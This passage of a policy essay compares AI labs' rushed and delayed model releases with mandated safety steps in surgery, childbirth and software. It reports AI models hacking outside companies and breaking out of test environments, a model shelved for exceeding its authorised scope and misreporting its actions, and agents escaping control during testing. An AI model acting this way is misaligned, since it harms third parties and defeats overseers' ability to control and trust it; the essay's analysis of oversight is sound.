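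- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems that are critical.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

The pause followed several security incidents that summer. In July the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. OpenAI's staff realised only after this disclosure that the company's models had broken out of their test environment for a second time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged three cases in which its models hacked outside companies. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in the attacks on Hugging Face, but the attacks made it much easier to imagine what a more capable model could do.

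OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after Axios first reported the pause. It initially restricted the model to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The company had tested the model against known ways of bypassing its safeguards and run new automated attacks on it. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so nobody outside the company can say how much time the pause added.

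OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one evaluation of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and another of whether it reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the release because of these results, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

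The public learned of the decision from the Wall Street Journal on 28 September. OpenAI confirmed it later that day, and Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI may have planned to announce the cancellation itself, but because the news leaked first, this case was not purely a company advertising its own caution.

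OpenAI gave up less than it might seem when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and that OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models only the week before. Customers still had a very capable model to use. Businesses also have good reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and conceals what it did, so cancelling the model largely served OpenAI's commercial interests as well as safety.

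### What Anthropic delayed

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners in cyber defence. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later said the company had had Mythos-class models since February. It did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

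The delay was at most the four months between February and June, since every company needs some time to prepare a finished model for release. The account also comes from Amodei's defence of Anthropic against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked proposal for an AI safety law. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. Any decisions that put money ahead of safety would be just as relevant, but a chief executive is unlikely to list them.

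A second round of delays followed in the autumn. Amodei described them in an essay on 30 November, but press reports disagreed about what he had announced. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, said the six-week delay applied to the model's public release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, said it applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of data. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general release.

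The passages they quote from the essay describe three different decisions, and the six weeks apply only to the last.

| What Anthropic delayed | Until when | Amodei's reason |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While the company continued testing | It wanted stronger monitoring and controls |
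| Pretraining of the next generation | January instead of November, or later | It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment |

The first delay came after Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, fell short of its own standard. The second delay gave the company more time to test the model before most of its staff could use it, which matters because a model can do harm inside a company before any customer has access to it.

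Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had caused the third delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay sets Anthropic's research back by less than six weeks because the company continued smaller experiments. Amodei expected these to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. Outsiders also never saw the original schedule, so they have to trust the company that pretraining would have begun in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic was moving more than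 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders of its capabilities work, to alignment and security. This may be a better sign of commitment than the delay, because a company can easily relabel a slipped date, while reassigning staff takes them off its next product.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, doubts that such decisions amount to a safe strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages. But he argues that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside. He considers even the company's best practices "woefully inadequate" for the systems it is trying to build.

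### What separates the two groups

The table compares the main releases and delays. It leaves out the two cases from court testimony, because too little is known about them, and Anthropic's policy change, because it did not concern a particular model.

| Case | Known problem before the decision | Competition | How outsiders learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Staff complained about lack of time | Google launched a day later, according to lawsuits | Anonymous staff | Released after one week of tests |
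| OpenAI's testing, 2025 | Testers complained about lack of time | Several close rivals | Anonymous sources | Released after days of tests |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | None known | Several close rivals | Missing system card | Released without a system card |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, 2025 | Company wanted more time | Rival launched the same day | Company | Delayed |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Hacking ability | Lead of several months | Company | Restricted until June |
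| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Potentially critical hacking ability | Close race with Anthropic | Company | Slowed, then released in phases |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Worse results on two tests | Predecessor already on sale | Press, then company | Cancelled |
| Anthropic's general release, 2026 | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Close race | Company | Paused |
| Anthropic's next pretraining, 2026 | No incident | Close race | Company | Delayed at least six weeks |

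The clearest difference between the releases held back and the rushed ones is whether the company had a concrete finding about the model or its safeguards. In four of the six cases of restraint, the company had identified a dangerous ability, a bad test result or a weak safeguard. In the cases of rushed testing, staff objected only in general terms that there was too little time. A manager can easily overrule that objection when nobody can say what the extra weeks would reveal, but will find it much harder to release a model after an evaluator has documented that it deceives people more than the last one did.

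This difference is partly circular, though, because a rushed evaluation is less likely to find a problem that would give anyone a reason to stop the release. If OpenAI had tested GPT-6.1 Astra for a day and missed the deception, the model might have gone on sale in October without anyone listing it as a rushed release.

The rushed cases also concern how much time and effort a company puts into looking for problems, while most of the others concern what it does after finding one. A company can put too little effort into looking and still respond well to what it finds. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show how long the evaluators had, and the single week of testing for GPT-4o doesn't mean that the company would have ignored an alarming result. It had a fallback ready in case there was one.

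Recent incidents may have made companies more cautious. OpenAI slowed Astra within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the following month, after finding in tests that the model tended to act without permission, the same problem that had occurred over the summer. But Anthropic restricted Mythos before those incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, after some of the incidents had become public, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic's own delays came months later.

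A commercial lead makes it easier for a company to delay a model for safety. Anthropic could hold back Mythos for months and still be ahead, much as the leader in the race model can take more safety precautions when its lead is large. OpenAI had similar room to slow GPT-6.1 Astra because Astra's predecessor was already one of the best models available. A lead is not essential, however, since OpenAI slowed Astra and Anthropic postponed pretraining while the two were competing closely.

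The evidence on the effect of rivals' launch dates is weaker still. If the lawsuits are right, OpenAI shortened its testing of GPT-4o because of Google's event, but it did not do the same for its downloadable model because of Moonshot's launch. This may be because a company gains attention by launching the day before a rival, but not by launching the day after a better model appears.

The type of danger may matter as much as any of these. Most of the 2026 delays involved cyberattacks or agents that act without permission. Such harm can occur within days of a release, and investigators may be able to trace it to a particular model. The company that caused it will bear some of the harm itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and attention from governments. By contrast, the harm from the skipped tests and unread code reviews in earlier examples comes late and often falls on somebody else. Companies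 may therefore be less careful about harms that are slow or hard to trace.

All these comparisons have the same weakness. The rushed cases date from 2025 or earlier, while nearly all the restraint comes from 2026, when the models were more dangerous, the public was more worried and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Amodei published his essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. A listing could push a company either way, because investors want new products but would also suffer from a disaster. With so few cases, nobody can separate these influences, but a company's character alone can't explain the difference, since OpenAI appears in both groups.

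### Why the public cases are a biased sample

Companies have more reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety than that they cut a test short. The public usually learns about a shortened test only if somebody discloses confidential information. The three people who told the Washington Post about GPT-4o spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Former employees can speak more freely, and courts can compel testimony, but that may take years. Campbell testified about GPT-4 roughly three years after its public launch.

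Public reports can give a misleading picture of how often companies rush safety checks. Suppose companies make 100 release decisions. They rush the checks in 30 cases, delay the release for safety in 10, and test properly before an ordinary release in the other 60. If one in ten rushed checks leaks and companies announce nine in ten delays, the public will hear about three rushed releases and nine delays, even though rushed releases were three times as common.

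The bias can also work against companies. A team that postpones a model for two weeks to repeat a test may never mention it. The 60 releases with proper testing give journalists little to write about, so news readers could conclude that companies either rush releases or hold them back, and seldom finish testing on time. A company whose employees talk to reporters can look worse than one whose employees keep silent. The rushed releases described here all involve OpenAI, and its rivals may have tested more carefully or just had fewer leaks.

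The quality of the evidence also differs between the groups. Leaks tend to come from people who are unhappy with a decision and may know only some of the reasons for it. The testers who complained about having one week to test GPT-4o may not have known about the fallback plan. Announcements come from people who know all the facts but choose which to disclose. They can present a delay as a sacrifice for safety even if the model also had technical problems or the company was short of computing power.

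OpenAI squeezed testing of one major model into a single week and cancelled another model after bad results. Case reports like these show that such things happen, and sometimes how, but not how often companies do either or whether the balance is improving. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, told the Post in 2024 that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully follow their internal policies. Announcements of delays do not solve this problem, because they cover only the releases that a company wants people to know about.

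Outsiders could compare testing times across all models, including the unremarkable ones, if each system card stated when the evaluators received the final version, when they finished, which planned tests they dropped and when the company set its launch date. Companies could still spend many weeks on poor tests, but they could no longer hide a short testing period by leaving out the dates.

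## What happened when a safety step was made compulsory

A developer that rushed its tests has little reason to publish the test dates unless it is required to. Governments and employers have made other safety steps compulsory, and researchers have had time to study the results in surgery and software. A mandate can fail because people complete only the paperwork, or because the step prevents less harm than expected even when people do it.

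### Did the surgical checklist save lives?

WHO launched its campaign for safer surgery in June 2008. The National Patient Safety Agency then required every hospital in England and Wales to introduce WHO's surgical checklist by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*.

The best-known evidence for the surgical checklist came from Haynes and colleagues (2009), who compared patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals adopted a 19-item version. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and *Surgical checklists* reports that deaths fell by 47%. But a before-and-after study cannot separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. The hospitals may have been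 improving anyway, and staff who knew that researchers were counting complications may have taken more care.

Haugen and colleagues (2015) addressed part of this problem with a stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals. In this design, every group eventually adopts the new procedure, in random order. If orthopaedic surgeons start using the checklist in March and urologists in May, the researchers can compare the two groups in April, when only the orthopaedic surgeons are using it. This makes them less likely to mistake a general improvement at the hospital for an effect of the checklist.

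Haugen's team introduced the checklist in five specialties in random order, and complications fell sharply. But *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, points out that the operations with and without the checklist differed in specialty and type of anaesthesia. Haugen's team also excluded 25.6% of the operations in the checklist phase because the surgical teams had not complied with the checklist, and did not examine why. If surgical teams tended to skip the checklist when an operation was urgent or going badly, these exclusions removed some of the riskiest patients from the checklist group only.

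The largest study came from Ontario, where hospitals had to report how often they used the checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted it with three months afterwards. Their study included 109,341 patients before adoption and 106,360 after, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, and they found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

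| Study | Complications, without and with the checklist | Deaths, without and with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes, eight countries | 11.0% and 7.0% | 1.5% and 0.8% |
| Haugen, Norway | 19.9% and 11.5% | 1.6% and 1.0% (not significant) |
| Urbach, Ontario | 3.9% and 3.8% (not significant) | 0.71% and 0.65% (not significant) |

Ontario's hospitals may have adopted the checklist without really using it. Facey and colleagues later found nurses in the province ticking boxes for debriefings that never took place. Three months may also be too short for teams to learn a new routine, although they could equally have lost interest during a longer study. Urbach's team relied on administrative records, which probably omit many complications and so might not show an improvement.

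The early results may also have overstated the effect. Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range includes a worthwhile benefit, but not the 47% fall that Haynes and colleagues found. Some of their eight hospitals were in countries much poorer than Canada, where teams may have had more to gain from basic checks.

A modest benefit and inconsistent use could together explain the result. Suppose the checklist prevents one complication in ten when a team uses it properly, and a mandate raises proper use from 30% of operations to 60%. The complication rate would then fall by only about 3%, for example from 4.00% of operations to 3.88%. Even a study as large as Ontario's would miss a change that small more often than not.

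What a hospital should do next depends on which explanation is right. If teams aren't using an effective checklist, managers should work on getting them to use it. If the checklist prevents little harm even when used, stricter enforcement would take up time for a small gain. Death rates alone can't show which is the case, so researchers also need to watch what teams do.

### When people do the step and outcomes stay the same

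The BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, measured both. In *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) matched 120 health facilities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair for an eight-month coaching programme. Coaches encouraged birth attendants to use a WHO checklist of 28 practices, such as washing their hands and giving oxytocin after the birth to prevent heavy bleeding. The coaches visited each facility about 42 times, twice a week at first and monthly towards the end.

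This was persuasion and support, not a mandate, but it involved far more effort to get people to do the work than most mandates do. Independent observers watched nearly 4,900 births at 30 of the facilities.

| Share of observed births or practices | Two months into coaching | Four months after coaching ended |
|---|---|---|
| Practices performed, coached facilities | 73% | 62% |
| Practices performed, other facilities | 42% | 44% |
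| Checklist used at admission, coached facilities | 57% | 17% |
| Checklist used within an hour after birth, coached facilities | 74% | 35% |
| Oxytocin given soon after birth, coached facilities | 80% | 54% |

Use of the checklist fell sharply after the coaches left, while the practices it listed declined more slowly. Some attendants may have learned the items and stopped using the paper checklist, though Semrau and colleagues also mention that facilities may have run out of copies. A manager who counted only completed checklists would have overestimated how far care had deteriorated.

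Attendants also performed the practices much more often when a coach was present. *Improving Adherence to Essential Birth Practices Using the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist* reports that by the final month, attendants performed 35 of 39 practices more than 90% of the time with a coach there. After two months of coaching, independent observers who came when no coach was present found rates about 24 percentage points lower for a subset of the practices. Judging the programme by the coaches' records would therefore have made it seem more successful than it was.

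Attendants at the coached facilities did much more of the recommended work, but mothers and babies had no better outcomes. Among more than 157,000 births, 15.1% at coached facilities and 15.3% at the others ended in a stillbirth, a death or a severe complication for the mother within seven days. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial does not quite rule out the 15% reduction the researchers had hoped for, but the best estimate is close to zero. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020) found in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* that more frequent coaching was associated with more of the recommended practices but not with better health.

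Semrau and colleagues maintain that the practices are useful, because each has separate evidence behind it. They suggest that the improvements may have been too small where they mattered. Even with coaching, attendants washed their hands properly in only 35% of cases. They placed 79% of newborns against the mother's skin, but only 19% were still there an hour later. The programme also supplied no medicines or clinical training, and many women may have arrived in poor health or needed a more capable hospital.

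Birth attendants measured blood pressure more often, but they did not give more magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents the seizures that can follow dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. A measurement helps the patient only if somebody acts on it, and the same is true of tests for dangerous abilities in an AI model.

### Microsoft's compulsory security process

Microsoft made security work compulsory after a series of crises in which worms attacked its software. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Lambert (2006), in *Security Engineering in Windows Vista*, lists Code Red, Nimda, SQL Slammer and Blaster among those he lived through as a security manager at the company. In January 2002, after the first two, Bill Gates emailed staff, challenging them to make Microsoft's products more secure and reliable.

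Microsoft then gave most of its developers a month-long course in secure programming. Work on Windows Server 2003 almost stopped during the course, according to RCPmag's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). Microsoft later turned these emergency measures into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which its senior leaders authorised in about 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*.

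Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the process they helped to run. It applied to any software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was meant for use in an organisation. A children's game that did none of these things was exempt. The main steps were as follows:

1. At the start of a project, the team got an adviser from the company's central security team, who told it which security milestones it would have to meet.
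2. During design, the team worked out what an attacker might want from each component and how they could reach it. The central team considered this step, called threat modelling, the most valuable.
3. During programming, developers ran tools that scan code for known kinds of flaw, reviewed code by hand and fed the program malformed data to see whether it failed.
4. Once the features were complete, the team did another round of security reviews and tests, which included old code carried over from earlier versions.
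5. Two to six months before completion, the central team carried out a Final Security Review.

Engineers also had to take security training every year. Howard told eWeek, in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that the requirements were "absolutely mandatory" and that the order came from Gates and chief executive Steve Ballmer.

Under the rule, software could not be released without a final review. Poor results did not automatically block a release, because the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". It gave senior managers a picture of how well the product would withstand attack. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the team was supposed to fix the cause. The timing made this realistic, because a team that learns of a serious weakness months before completion can still address it. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, had one week for GPT-4o, and the launch date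 was already set.

According to Microsoft, Windows 2000 Server needed 40 security bulletins rated critical or important in its first 320 days on the market, and Windows Server 2003 needed nine over the same length of time, a fall of 78%. A broader count in eWeek gives 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for its successor, a fall of 61%.

This is still a comparison of two products from one company, with no similar product that went without the process. Bulletins count the flaws that people found and reported, and that number depends partly on how hard outsiders were looking. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated the old bulletins afterwards. Lipner and Howard call it "premature" to make conclusive claims and note that the samples are small.

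The evidence also shows the effect of the emergency more clearly than the effect of the mandate. Microsoft developed Windows Server 2003 before the SDL became compulsory. Only part of the process was in place, but security had Gates's personal attention and other work nearly stopped. A team may follow the same rules with less conviction years later, on its fifth release. Lipner and Howard write that the early security drives significantly affected schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management.

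The most useful part of the case may be that Microsoft gave its developers instructions, training and time together, and accepted that products would be late. The developers in Poller and colleagues' study had the training but not the time, and they kept building features as before.

### What the AI laws compel

As of December 2026, the main American laws on frontier AI require companies to publish safety policies and follow them, but let the companies choose the tests. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

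Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law takes this approach because companies have much of the expertise and AI changes so fast that detailed rules could soon be obsolete. It leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies a role in checking their claims. They also say that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems, and that until it does, the state will find it easier to trust developers' claims than to check them.

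New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must register with a new state office and publish a safety framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never see them. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. A comparable law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027.

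The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Under the Act as adopted, these duties applied from August 2025, and the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026.

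| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Published safety policy** | Yes, and the company must follow it | Yes | No general duty to publish one |
| **Specific duty to test a model** | No, beyond what the company's own policy promises | No, beyond what the company's own policy promises | Yes |
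| **Incident reports** | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes |
| **Highest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million under the European rule, but only $1 million, about half an hour's revenue, for a single violation in California. The American fines can add up if a company breaks the law repeatedly. But one fine would not deter a company that stood to gain tens of millions of dollars from an earlier launch, though it might fear the publicity and lawsuits that could follow.

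The European duty to test is also less demanding than it may appear, because the Act does not specify how long an evaluation must take or how hard evaluators must try to draw out a hidden ability. A regulator would have to show that a short evaluation fell below the state of the art, which changes within months and which the companies know best.

### The first disputes

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group said the framework required special safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities for any model with that rating, and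 that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this. The company admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute measures and its own experts' judgement.

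Nathan Calvin of Encode AI did not find the wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law in effect required only that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Whoever is right, the dispute exposes a weakness in a law that holds companies to their own promises. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and supplied the evidence that the model fell outside it. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that makes specific commitments takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids, even if both do the same safety work. If OpenAI's framework had never mentioned these safeguards, nobody could have accused it of leaving them out.

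California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a model, but one of the OpenAI models involved in the July hacking of Hugging Face was still unreleased, according to KQED. Definitions of reportable incidents can also leave gaps. In New York, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but a hack can do great damage without injuring anyone. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, said the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who suspects that stricter rules would also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

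On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate SB 53 and apply to businesses of every kind. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped, failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

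OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, a state that could demand documents still struggled to learn what had happened inside a company after a highly publicised incident. It would be even harder to find out that an evaluation had ended two weeks early if nothing had visibly gone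 wrong.

### When a mandate changes what people do

Ontario and Microsoft both imposed a rule and had someone record whether staff followed it. In Ontario, nurses had to confirm that checks had been done, but they could not make surgeons do them. At Microsoft, reviewers from another team examined the software itself, and the product could not go on sale until they had finished. The company also set time aside for the work. These measures probably helped make its software more secure.

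Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, and Microsoft had a commercial motive that Ontario's hospitals lacked, since its customers were angry about the worms. But BetterBirth suggests that having someone watch the work has a large effect by itself. Attendants did more of the checklist's steps when a coach was in the room, fewer when the coach was away, and fewer still after the visits ended, although the checklist stayed the same. A mandate that relies on supervision may therefore need it permanently, unless software or equipment stops people from continuing when they have skipped a step.

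The American AI laws are more like Ontario's rule than Microsoft's, because the state mostly sees what developers report. The laws will probably get nearly every large developer to publish a framework that critics can hold it to, but they put much less pressure on developers to make their tests long enough or good enough.

Comparing companies' frameworks from before and after the laws took effect could show how companies are responding. If the commitments become more specific, with named tests and minimum testing times, the companies probably intend to do the work. If numbers and firm promises disappear, the laws may have led companies to write policies too vague to break.

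## Defaults, technical gates, monitoring and rewards

A written rule needs someone to enforce it, and supervisors are expensive and can't always be present. Employers and platforms can instead arrange work so that a safety step comes up at a convenient moment, happens automatically, or blocks all other work until someone completes it. They can also monitor people, set aside time for safety work in advance, or reward those who do it. Software companies and hospitals have tried several of these measures for years, but AI developers began to try some of them only in 2026.

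### The same warnings at two different moments

Facebook uses a program called Infer to find likely bugs in code without running it, such as the use of a missing value that would make an app crash. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company introduced it. At first, Infer checked all the code of Facebook's Android apps every night and produced a list of problems. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of these to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than one in five warnings was a false alarm.

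The team then had Infer check each proposed change when a developer submitted it for code review, and post its warnings as comments on the code. Developers now fixed more than 70% of the problems, although Infer's analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

Facebook had not given anyone more time. Distefano and colleagues point to the effort of switching between tasks. A developer who received a warning from the overnight list had to stop their current work and remember how older code worked. During review, a developer was already thinking about the code and expecting to change it. It was also clear who should make the fix, because the warning went to the person who had just written the code.

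The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of bugs were different. Those on the overnight list were in code that people already used, and some had probably been there for months without causing a complaint, so developers may have been right to consider them less urgent. Facebook also tried the overnight list with only a few dozen bugs.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experience with lists. In 2009, Google set aside a week for engineers to review 3,954 warnings from a bug-finding tool. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Later, Google asked developers about errors of the same kind found at different stages. Developers considered 74% of the errors found in new code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the product.

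Early warnings stop working if too many of them are useless. Google lets developers mark a warning as not useful, and a check that annoys them in more than about 10% of cases must be improved or removed. Hospitals have often been less strict. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of systems that warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. This is alarm fatigue, in which people who see many pointless warnings learn to dismiss them all, including the occasional one that matters.

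### Two-factor login

A warning lets developers decide whether to take a safety step, while a gate requires them to take it. Attackers who steal a developer's password can add malicious code to software that thousands of companies use. Two-factor login makes this harder because the attacker also needs a second credential, such as a code from the developer's phone.

GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, had offered two-factor login since 2013. In May 2022, it reported that about 16.5% of active users had switched it on, and announced that everyone who contributed code would need it by the end of 2023. GitHub introduced the rule group by group, with 45 days' notice and a further week for people who missed the deadline. People who still hadn't set up two-factor login after that week could not use their accounts normally until they did. In April 2024, GitHub reported that about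 95% of the contributors it had required to use two-factor login in 2023 had complied.

The two percentages describe different groups, so the rise was smaller across the site as a whole. GitHub also reported that use among all active contributors had grown by 54%, which would raise a 16.5% share to only about 25%. Where the gate applied, though, use rose within months to a level it had not reached in nine years of being optional.

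The Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes most of the free add-on packages for Python, began requiring two-factor authentication for its most popular projects in 2022 and extended the requirement to all users in January 2024. Workarounds are more informative than uptake figures here, because anyone who wants to manage a project has to comply. When PyPI designated the package atomicwrites as critical, its maintainer deleted it and uploaded it again to lose the label, which removed old versions that other people's software needed. The maintainer, a volunteer, objected to doing extra work for the benefit of companies that used his code for free.

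Attackers can also get around two-factor login. In September 2025, a maintainer of very popular JavaScript packages entered his password and two-factor code on a fake login page, and the attacker published malicious versions of the packages. Even if every maintainer on a platform uses two-factor login, its operators may still know little about how much safer the software has become.

### Leaked passwords and keys

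Programs often need a password or a digital key to use another service. Developers sometimes paste the key into their code for testing and forget to remove it before they publish the code. Anyone can then copy the key, and attackers constantly run automated searches for new ones.

GitHub can scan code as a developer uploads it and block the upload if it contains something that looks like a known type of key. At first, developers had to switch this on. In February 2024, GitHub began turning it on by default for public code, after detecting more than a million leaked keys and other secrets there in the first eight weeks of the year.

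A blocked developer can remove the key or override the block by giving a reason, such as that the key is only for tests, the alarm is false, or they will fix it later. The last reason resembles the tick that the nurses in Ontario put next to a debriefing that had not happened, because it lets work continue on a promise that might go unchecked. Outsiders cannot see how often developers choose this option, so they cannot compare the rate of these overrides with the number of blocked leaks.

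GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 23.8 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2024, 25% more than the year before. The total might have grown faster without GitHub's default block, since people published more code and GitGuardian's detection may have improved. But more than half of the leaks were generic secrets, such as ordinary passwords, which are hard to block automatically because they have no standard format. A developer who assumes that GitHub will catch every mistake could become less careful with these.

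### When a gate blocks urgent work

GitHub and PyPI did not keep a comparison group without the new rules, but researchers in Philadelphia kept one when they tested a gate in two hospitals. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to order drugs with or without the gate. It blocked orders for the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong, with few ways round it. Clinicians without the gate had the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist could step in.

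Clinicians with the gate gave up the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for those without it. This is strong evidence that a gate changes what people do. However, the researchers ended the trial early because the gate had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The gate blocked 194 orders, so it caused or could have caused serious harm in about 2% of them.

If attackers are exploiting a flaw at night, a gate that requires a colleague's approval can delay the fix until someone wakes up. Many teams therefore keep an emergency override that works immediately, notifies other people and leaves a record for review the next day. This preserves most of the gate's value as long as people rarely use the override. If a team uses the override for every late feature, approval becomes optional again.

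### A budget for failures

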